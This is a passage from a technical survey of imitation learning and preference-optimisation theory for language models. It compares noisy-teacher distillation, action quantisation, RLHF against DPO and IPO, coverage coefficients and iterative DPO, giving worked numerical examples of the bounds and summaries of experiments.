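so that at each step it follows the expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. Cloning still matches the noisy teacher at the usual rate, but this may not be worth much. If η is 0.01 and any wrong step spoils a 100-step solution, a teacher whose expert never fails succeeds only 37% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher has no gap to the teacher and a gap of 0.63 to the expert.

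Sriraman and colleagues prove that, to compete with the clean expert, even an offline learner that knows η and ν needs the number of demonstrations to grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−(H+2)). This factor is about 1,600 for η = 0.2 and H = 31, but less than 3 for η = 0.01 and H = 100, so noise is a serious obstacle only when η is well above 1/H.

To see where the exponential comes from, suppose that every wrong step leads to a dead end and that two candidate experts differ only in the last of 31 steps. With η = 0.2 and noise that always picks a wrong action, about one recorded trajectory in 800 reaches that step. The others don't show what the expert would do there, even though the clean expert reaches it every time. A student that generates its own solutions can avoid the dead ends. Once it has learned the first 30 steps, it can reach the last step on every attempt, and a few queries are enough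 to learn the right action there because the teacher gives it 80% of the time.

For a deterministic expert and unknown noise, the number of rounds of interaction needed for a gap of ε is of order

log|Π| / ( ε·(1 − η(1 + ρ))² ),

where ρ is now the largest probability that ν gives to any one action. The number doesn't depend on the horizon. The expression 1 − η(1 + ρ) is the smallest possible margin between the teacher's probability for the right action, at least 1 − η, and its probability for any wrong one, at most ηρ. With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the margin is 0.7, and the noise only doubles the number of rounds. For random experts, with known noise, their algorithm needs on the order of H²·log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) rounds, which is within a factor of H of the best possible.

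The analysis also leads to a new training loss. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, including their noise. Sriraman and colleagues' variant, NAIL, adds the same noise to the student's probabilities before comparing them with the teacher's. It also generates the training responses the way the student will generate responses in use, for instance by always taking the most likely token.

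They tested NAIL on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted at a rate of 0 or 0.2, and on GSM-8K's grade-school math problems, where the teacher sampled at a temperature of 1 or 4. (A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely.) NAIL performed about as well as cloning and ordinary distillation when there was little noise, and much better than both when there was a lot. A temperature of 4 is far higher than developers normally use, so the GSM-8K experiment shows that the mechanism exists in language models but not how much it contributes to the success of distillation in practice. Real teachers may also make systematic mistakes, in which case their most likely action isn't the right one.

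On-policy distillation does not learn from a fixed dataset, since the teacher evaluates text that the student writes during training. This is practical when the teacher is a model that can evaluate any text, but human demonstrators would have to continue thousands of half-finished and possibly wrong responses.

### Quantised actions

Robot actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, but a transformer chooses among a finite number of tokens. Developers therefore round each action to one of a set of representative values, which introduces another kind of error. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study how this rounding affects the imitation gap.

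The demonstrated states resulted from the exact actions, but the robot will execute the rounded ones. Even a policy that predicts the rounded actions perfectly therefore drifts away from the demonstrated states, and more data don't remove the drift. Its size depends on the physics. Suppose rounding changes each action by at most 0.01. If the effect of each change shrinks by 10% per step, the accumulated deviation in the state never exceeds 0.1. If the effect grows by 10% per step, the deviation can exceed 1,000 after 100 steps.

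Cao and Xie prove that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the process is stable in this sense and the rounded policy is smooth. Smooth means that a small change in the state rarely changes the policy's rounded action. The statistical part of the bound has the same rate as without rounding. Ordinary continuity is not enough, since a continuous policy that imitates a continuous demonstrator can still have errors that grow exponentially.

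The gap also depends on the rounding method. Dividing each action into equal bins limits the rounding error for every action. A learned set of representative actions can have a smaller average error on the demonstrations, but the rounded action can change abruptly when the state changes slightly, so a low rounding error on the data does not guarantee a small gap. Text needs no rounding because the demonstrator's actions are already tokens.

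### Doing better than the demonstrator

Demonstrations are enough when the demonstrator is good and the learner can copy the relevant behaviour. If the demonstrator's shortfall is 0.02 and the imitation gap is 0.10, a developer should collect more demonstrations, because ten times as many could reduce the total gap of 0.12 by up to 0.10. If the two numbers are swapped, the same increase could reduce the total gap by at most 0.02.

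Without rewards, a learner has no general way to improve on the demonstrator. Suppose a doctor gives drug A to 80% of identical patients and drug B to the rest, and the records omit the outcomes. Giving everyone A raises the cure rate from 80% to 100% if only A works, but lowers it from 20% to zero if only B works. The learner can choose A if it assumes, much as the noisy-teacher model does, that the doctor's more frequent choice is the better one. That assumption substitutes for information about the reward, and the learner can't confirm it from the demonstrations.

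A developer who plans to add rewards later may want something other than the best imitation. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that cloning can leave out actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. In the tabular setting, an action missing from the data gets zero probability, so reinforcement learning that starts from the cloned policy never tries it. For any ε up to 1/8, they construct a problem in which, with fewer than about 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy restricted to the cloned actions falls short of the demonstrator by more than ε.

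Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train on the posterior distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour, which spreads probability over more actions where there are few demonstrations. For example, if a state has two actions and all four demonstrations chose the first, cloning gives the second a probability of 0, while the posterior average under a uniform prior gives it 1/6. They prove that such a policy can cover the demonstrator's actions without a worse guarantee on its own imitation gap than cloning has. In simulated and real robotic tasks, policies trained this way improved faster and by more during later reinforcement learning.

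Comparisons between the demonstrator's own responses can also be enough to surpass the demonstrator. Suppose the rewards of these responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the demonstrator averages 0.5. A policy that takes the better of two responses averages 0.67, and its coverage coefficient relative to the demonstrator is only 4/3. Taking the best of 16 averages 0.94, with a coefficient of about 8. The imitation data already cover these policies reasonably well but don't show which response is better, and a fixed set of comparisons or rewards can supply that information.

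## Which assumptions a real language model breaks

The bounds for preference data assume that the model class contains the right function, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the data cover the comparator. The bounds also leave out constants. For real language models, the first two assumptions are approximations of unknown quality, coverage is very hard to measure, and the constants can be so large that a bound doesn't rule out any gap.

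### When the reward model or the policy is too small

Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy it trains. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when the reward class does not contain the true reward, or the policy class does not contain the best regularised policy. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any loss comes from the limits of the two classes. They measure this loss on the regularised objective.

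| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the regularised optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| yes | no | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not |
| no | yes | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| no | no | equal if the two classes match, otherwise either may be better |

A small example shows how DPO can fail in the second row. Suppose π_ref gives responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and β = 1. The policy class contains only π_ref and a second policy, whose implicit rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 5. The second policy has exactly the right difference in implicit reward between A and B, but it gives C about 45% of the time.

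Only 2% of the comparisons involve C, so DPO hardly penalises this mistake. The second policy's expected loss is 0.041 above the minimum, compared with 0.055 for π_ref, so DPO chooses the second policy however many comparisons it has. RLHF with the exact reward keeps π_ref, because the regularised objective is 0.50 for π_ref and −1.03 for the second policy.

New comparisons between the second policy's own responses would expose the mistake in this example. But Shi and colleagues construct another problem in which DPO with new comparisons still falls short of RLHF, even when it samples them in a way designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

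In the third row, the reward model discards information before policy training begins. If the reward model can't distinguish a real citation from a fabricated one, even a larger policy can't learn the difference from its scores. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy class is more likely than a reward class of the same size to be too small. A reward model scores a complete response, but a policy has to assign a probability to the first token, and the right probability depends on how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, and π_ref reaches it 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's is about nine times as large under the regularised optimum as under π_ref. The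 reward model only has to identify correct answers, but the policy also has to represent these success rates.

This also affects how much data reward learning and DPO need. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. The optimal policy's first-token probabilities also depend on the rewards of the possible second tokens, and so generally on all d features. A reward learner with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero has a mean squared error of order at most √(k log d/n), ignoring smaller factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

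These two rates cross, which limits the conclusion. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, d/n is larger only below about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The bounds on the regularised gap are of order (k log d/n)^(1/4) for RLHF and d/n for DPO, times factors that depend on the data. Ignoring those factors, the bounds cross at about 15,000 comparisons, and with more data than that the theorem no longer proves that RLHF is better. The ordinary maximum-likelihood loss for reward models also lacks the sparsity penalty.

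Nika and colleagues (2024), in an earlier analysis summarised by Shi and colleagues, measure ordinary expected reward for linear rewards and log-linear policies. The statistical error is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000 and β = 0.1, DPO's error is smaller only above about 100,000 comparisons. If the reward class is too small, RLHF's bound gains a term for the reward that the class can't represent, and DPO's gains a term for the distance between the best regularised policy it can reach and the ideal regularised optimum.

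Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was more restricted than the policy. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially on the smaller datasets. These experiments used a small model and three random seeds, so they support the direction of the effects but not their size in a modern system.

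### Preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

A larger network can't help if no reward function explains the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure separately from the network's limits.

Let f(y₁, y₂) be the log-odds that judges prefer y₁ to y₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is a difference of rewards, so the log-odds around any triangle of responses must add up to zero:

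f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

The sum on the left is the curl of the triangle. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl I as the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently for the same prompt. They prove that I is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Cyclic preferences have a large curl, but preferences without a cycle can also have nonzero curl. Suppose 73% of judges prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. The ordering is consistent, but the log-odds of the first two comparisons add up to 2, while those of the third are only 1.1. The curl is the difference, 0.9, so no reward function can produce all three percentages.

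DPO's excess loss is its expected loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor of the comparisons could achieve. For a large enough network, the smallest excess loss is at most I/24, plus an approximation error that shrinks as the network grows. If all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²·I/6, whatever the size of the network.

These bounds can be close, as the earlier example with three groups of judges shows. In that example, each response beats another with probability 2/3, so the curl of a triangle of three different responses is 3·ln 2, or about 2.1. If π_ref gives each response a third of the time, I is 0.96, and the excess loss must lie between 0.018 and 0.040. By symmetry, the best reward function gives all three responses the same reward, and its excess loss is 0.038.

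Wills and colleagues convert the excess loss, which is not itself a suboptimality gap, into a bound on how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. A policy can do well on this measure even if both responses become less likely and the lost probability goes to a third, worse response. Bounding the regularised or ordinary gap would also require an argument about coverage, and if preferences are cyclic, the gap would first have to be defined differently, for example as the duality gap.

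The result is purely theoretical, and Wills and colleagues leave estimating I from data to future work. Estimating it would require many judges to compare the same responses. With ten judgements per pair in the example with 73%, 73% and 75%, sampling noise would add about 1.5 to the squared curl, whose true value is 0.8. An estimator could correct for this on average over many triangles, but not with only one judgement per pair.

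### The shape of the loss

For a pair of responses, let z be the winner's log(π/π_ref) minus the loser's. DPO minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βz)), which keeps falling as z grows. IPO, a related method, minimises the squared loss (βz − 1)², which falls until z = 1/β and then rises. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses both methods with one theorem.

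Their comparator π* is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair of responses. With the logistic loss and Bradley–Terry preferences, this is the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the learned policy's expected loss is ε above that of π*. Then

KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½·e^M·Cε/c.

Here c is the curvature of the loss, M is the largest size z can have, and C measures how well the data cover π*. The proof first uses the curvature to convert the excess loss into a bound of 2ε/c on the mean squared error in z over the compared pairs. It then uses C to bound the error on the responses of π*. The factor e^M comes from converting the estimated log-probabilities into probabilities that sum to 1, because one large overestimate can lower the probability of every other response.

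Unlike the squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere, the logistic loss is nearly flat when z is large, so the error in z can be large even when the excess loss is small. DPO makes this worse because it trains z to grow.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, for 20,000 steps of 32 comparisons each. A Gemini model compared the summaries with those of π_ref. The logistic and squared losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps, or 64,000 comparisons, and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked after a similar time but then stayed roughly level. For the squared loss, using π_ref in the log-ratio was slightly but consistently better than leaving it out.

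At the end of training, z averaged 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. The published curvatures are 0.00066 and 2.0, but they appear to leave out a factor of β². Multiplying by β², with β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for the squared loss, gives about 0.0000066 and 0.5.

A KL divergence of 0.02 would limit the loss of reward relative to π* to 10% of the reward range. With the values above, and even with C = 1, the theorem guarantees that divergence for the squared loss only if ε is below about 0.00003. For DPO, ε would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³⁹, because e^73.2 is about 6 × 10³¹. M should also be the maximum of z, so using the average understates it. The theorem is consistent with the collapse but provides no usable guarantee for the trained DPO policy.

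A smaller bound doesn't prove that the squared loss gives a better policy, since each loss has its own π*. The squared loss also fits Bradley–Terry preferences poorly. It trains βz towards the difference between the two responses' win probabilities. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The target is 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for the outer pair (2 and 0). A policy's βz values for the neighbouring pairs must add up to its value for the outer pair, but 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92, so no policy can match all three targets. The theorem's realisability assumption therefore fails for the squared loss when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO assumes.

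The advantage does not appear in every experiment either. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained two chat models on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.1% with DPO and 11.8% with IPO, and Llama-3-8B had 18.2% with DPO and 14.4% with IPO. IPO's squared loss seems to protect against the effects of long training, but a developer who stops DPO early may not need it.

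### Estimating coverage for whole responses

Developers who have the probabilities of both π and π_ref can in principle calculate the average density ratio C^π by drawing responses from π and averaging π/π_ref. In practice, a few very rare responses can dominate this average.

A rough model shows when the method breaks down. Suppose the logarithm of the density ratio follows a normal distribution over the responses of π. Its mean is the KL divergence K, and its variance must be 2K for the probabilities of π_ref to sum to 1, so C^π = e^(2K). At K = 1, C^π is about 7, and half of it comes from 8% of the responses, so a few hundred samples give a reasonable estimate. At K = 10, C^π is about 485 million, and half of it comes from one response in 250,000. A much smaller sample would usually contain none of these responses, and the estimate would be far too low with no sign of a problem.

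The KL divergence K is much easier to estimate, and it gives a lower bound on the coverage coefficient C^π without the normal assumption. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so C^π ≥ e^K. Song and colleagues measured divergences of 44.9 after DPO and 27.1 after HyPO, which imply coefficients of at least 3 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10¹¹.

Pessimistic guarantees depend only on the comparator's coefficient, not the learned policy's. But the same inequality limits which comparators they can use. A comparator with a coefficient of 25 has a KL divergence of at most ln 25, or 3.2, from π_ref. Best-of-n sampling with a small n stays within this limit, but a policy as far from π_ref as the trained models above exceeds it, so bounds based on density ratios can't explain why such a policy might be good.

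Function-based coefficients can be much smaller. In the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, C is the largest ratio, over all policies in the class, of the average squared error of centred log-probabilities under π* to the same average on the data. If similar responses have similar errors, C can be moderate even when some responses never appear in the data. However, calculating C requires π* and a search over the whole class. They report measured values of M and c but not of C.

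Another approach is to ignore the rarest failures of coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the share of good responses that are more than N times as likely under the distribution that produced them as under the pre-trained model. If this share is small, somewhat more than N samples from the model will usually include a response that is nearly as good, which a verifier can then select. They argue that ordinary next-token prediction improves this coverage faster than it improves the average log-loss, which would help explain why pre-training prepares a model for later reinforcement learning. A fixed set of comparisons provides no such verifier, so good coverage in this sense is not enough to choose the right response offline.

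### Putting numbers into a bound

Some of the error comes from the number of comparisons alone. Zhang and colleagues apply the maximum-likelihood bound from the analysis of imitation to preference models, and it has no hidden constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true preference probabilities is at most

2·log(|𝓕|/δ)/n,

where 𝓕 is a finite class that contains the true preference function. Take log(|𝓕|/δ) = 1,000 and n = 93,000, the approximate number of comparisons in the χPO summarisation experiment. The bound is then 0.022. For probabilities near one half, this allows a typical error of about 15 percentage points. An error of 1 point would require about 20 million comparisons.

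A bound on the policy also has to convert preference probabilities into rewards and carry the error over to the comparator. The χPO guarantee does both. With the best choice of β, the ordinary gap is of order

√C · V · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where R is the reward range and C is the comparator's average density ratio. The table sets V, the limit on differences in implicit reward, equal to R, and it takes the unknown constant to be 1.

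| R | C | log(\|Π\|/δ) | Bound at n = 93,000 | Comparisons needed for a gap of R/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.34 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 140 million |
| 2 | 25 | 1,000 | 57 | 7.5 billion |
| 5 | 25 | 1,000 | 57,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The gap cannot exceed R, so only the first row is informative at 93,000 comparisons. That row assumes a very small policy class. If every setting of the parameters counts as a separate policy, log|Π| = 100 corresponds to about nine 16-bit parameters, and log|Π| = 1,000 to about 90. As with demonstrations, nobody knows the right value of log|Π| for fine-tuning.

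The reward range R matters most because the bound grows exponentially with it. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 15,000, while raising C from 2 to 25 multiplies it by only 3.5.

The bound is loose. Trained on the same 93,000 comparisons, the χPO model wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries about 56% of the time. A developer can still use the theorem to identify which changes should help, such as better coverage or a penalty that grows with the density ratio, but not to decide whether 93,000 comparisons are enough.

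### Measuring a gap without the true reward

Researchers don't observe the average human reward J(π) directly, so they calculate a substitute. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model as a judge to choose the better of two summaries. Their instructions described the judge as preferring very short, high-quality summaries, so a model being evaluated could raise its win rate partly by writing less. Another judge, or the same judge with different instructions, might rank the models differently.

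A second approach treats a reward model as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the estimated reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. When the policy chose the best of n sampled responses, the gold reward was close to

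d·(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve reaches its peak at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

With a gold reward, researchers can estimate J(π̂) as accurately as they like. They still don't know the highest possible J, but the suboptimality gap is at least the difference in J between π̂ and any better policy. If π̂ gains 1.2 over the starting model and another policy gains 1.7, the gap for π̂ is at least 0.5.

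The gold reward model has errors, so a policy that scores highly on it may not please people. The artificial judgements usually follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. These experiments can therefore isolate the effects of limited data and poor coverage, but they remove the misspecification that Wills and colleagues study.

### Offline and iterative training on the same data

Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model on a fixed set of comparisons. The current policy then generates several responses to each new prompt, the preference model selects the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. This often works better than offline DPO, even though it uses no new human judgements. The improvement is puzzling because the preference model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data.

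To study this question, Zhang and colleagues used a gold reward model based on Mistral-7B to relabel the HH-RLHF conversation dataset and later to judge the results. The table gives the win rates of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses. For the last two columns, the researchers reversed a random 30% or 45% of the training labels.

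| Method | Clean labels (%) | 30% reversed (%) | 45% reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |

Each round of iterative DPO used a third of the prompts. With clean labels, iterative DPO was worse than offline DPO after the first two rounds and better after the third. Its gold reward was then 1.71 above that of the starting model, compared with 1.22 for offline DPO. Offline DPO's suboptimality gap was therefore at least 0.49.

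The usual explanation is that the iterative method trains on the policy's own responses, which improves coverage of the policies it might return. Zhang and colleagues argue that the separate preference model also matters. The preference model started from the same network as the DPO policy and used the same comparisons, but it estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

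The difference may come from the size of the two model classes. The preference model adds one output layer that turns the network's final features into a single score. DPO's implicit reward sums log-ratios over all the tokens, and each log-ratio depends on an output layer for the whole vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed labels, the DPO model could memorise the reversed labels but the preference model could not. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' argument that the reward is easier to learn than the policy.

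To test whether an offline method could use this advantage, Zhang and colleagues developed DP3O, which generates no new responses. It trains an explicit preference model on the fixed data and then trains the policy to match a mixture of the original labels and the model's estimated probabilities. If the preference model gives the winner a 60% chance of being preferred, DP3O's loss pushes less strongly than DPO's to keep increasing that response's probability relative to the loser's.

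With clean labels, DP3O closed about half of the 9.4-point difference between offline and iterative DPO, and it took 1.55 hours to train instead of 2.67. The results were worse when an implicit preference model supplied the probabilities. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an explicit preference model accounts for part of the difference. The other half may come from the fresh responses, although the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The benefit was smaller on the larger chat models. DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, and left their MT-Bench scores unchanged.

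Iterative DPO can do worse than offline DPO when the labels are noisy. If 45% of the labels are reversed, a response that judges would prefer 73% of the time wins only 52% of the recorded comparisons. The preference model then often picks the wrong response, and iterative DPO treats that choice as certain. The iterative policy's gold reward was 1.21 below the starting model's after the first round and 1.50 below after the third, while offline DPO gained 0.14. Compared with the best policy trained on clean labels, the iterative policy had a gap of at least 3.21, about twice offline DPO's 1.57.
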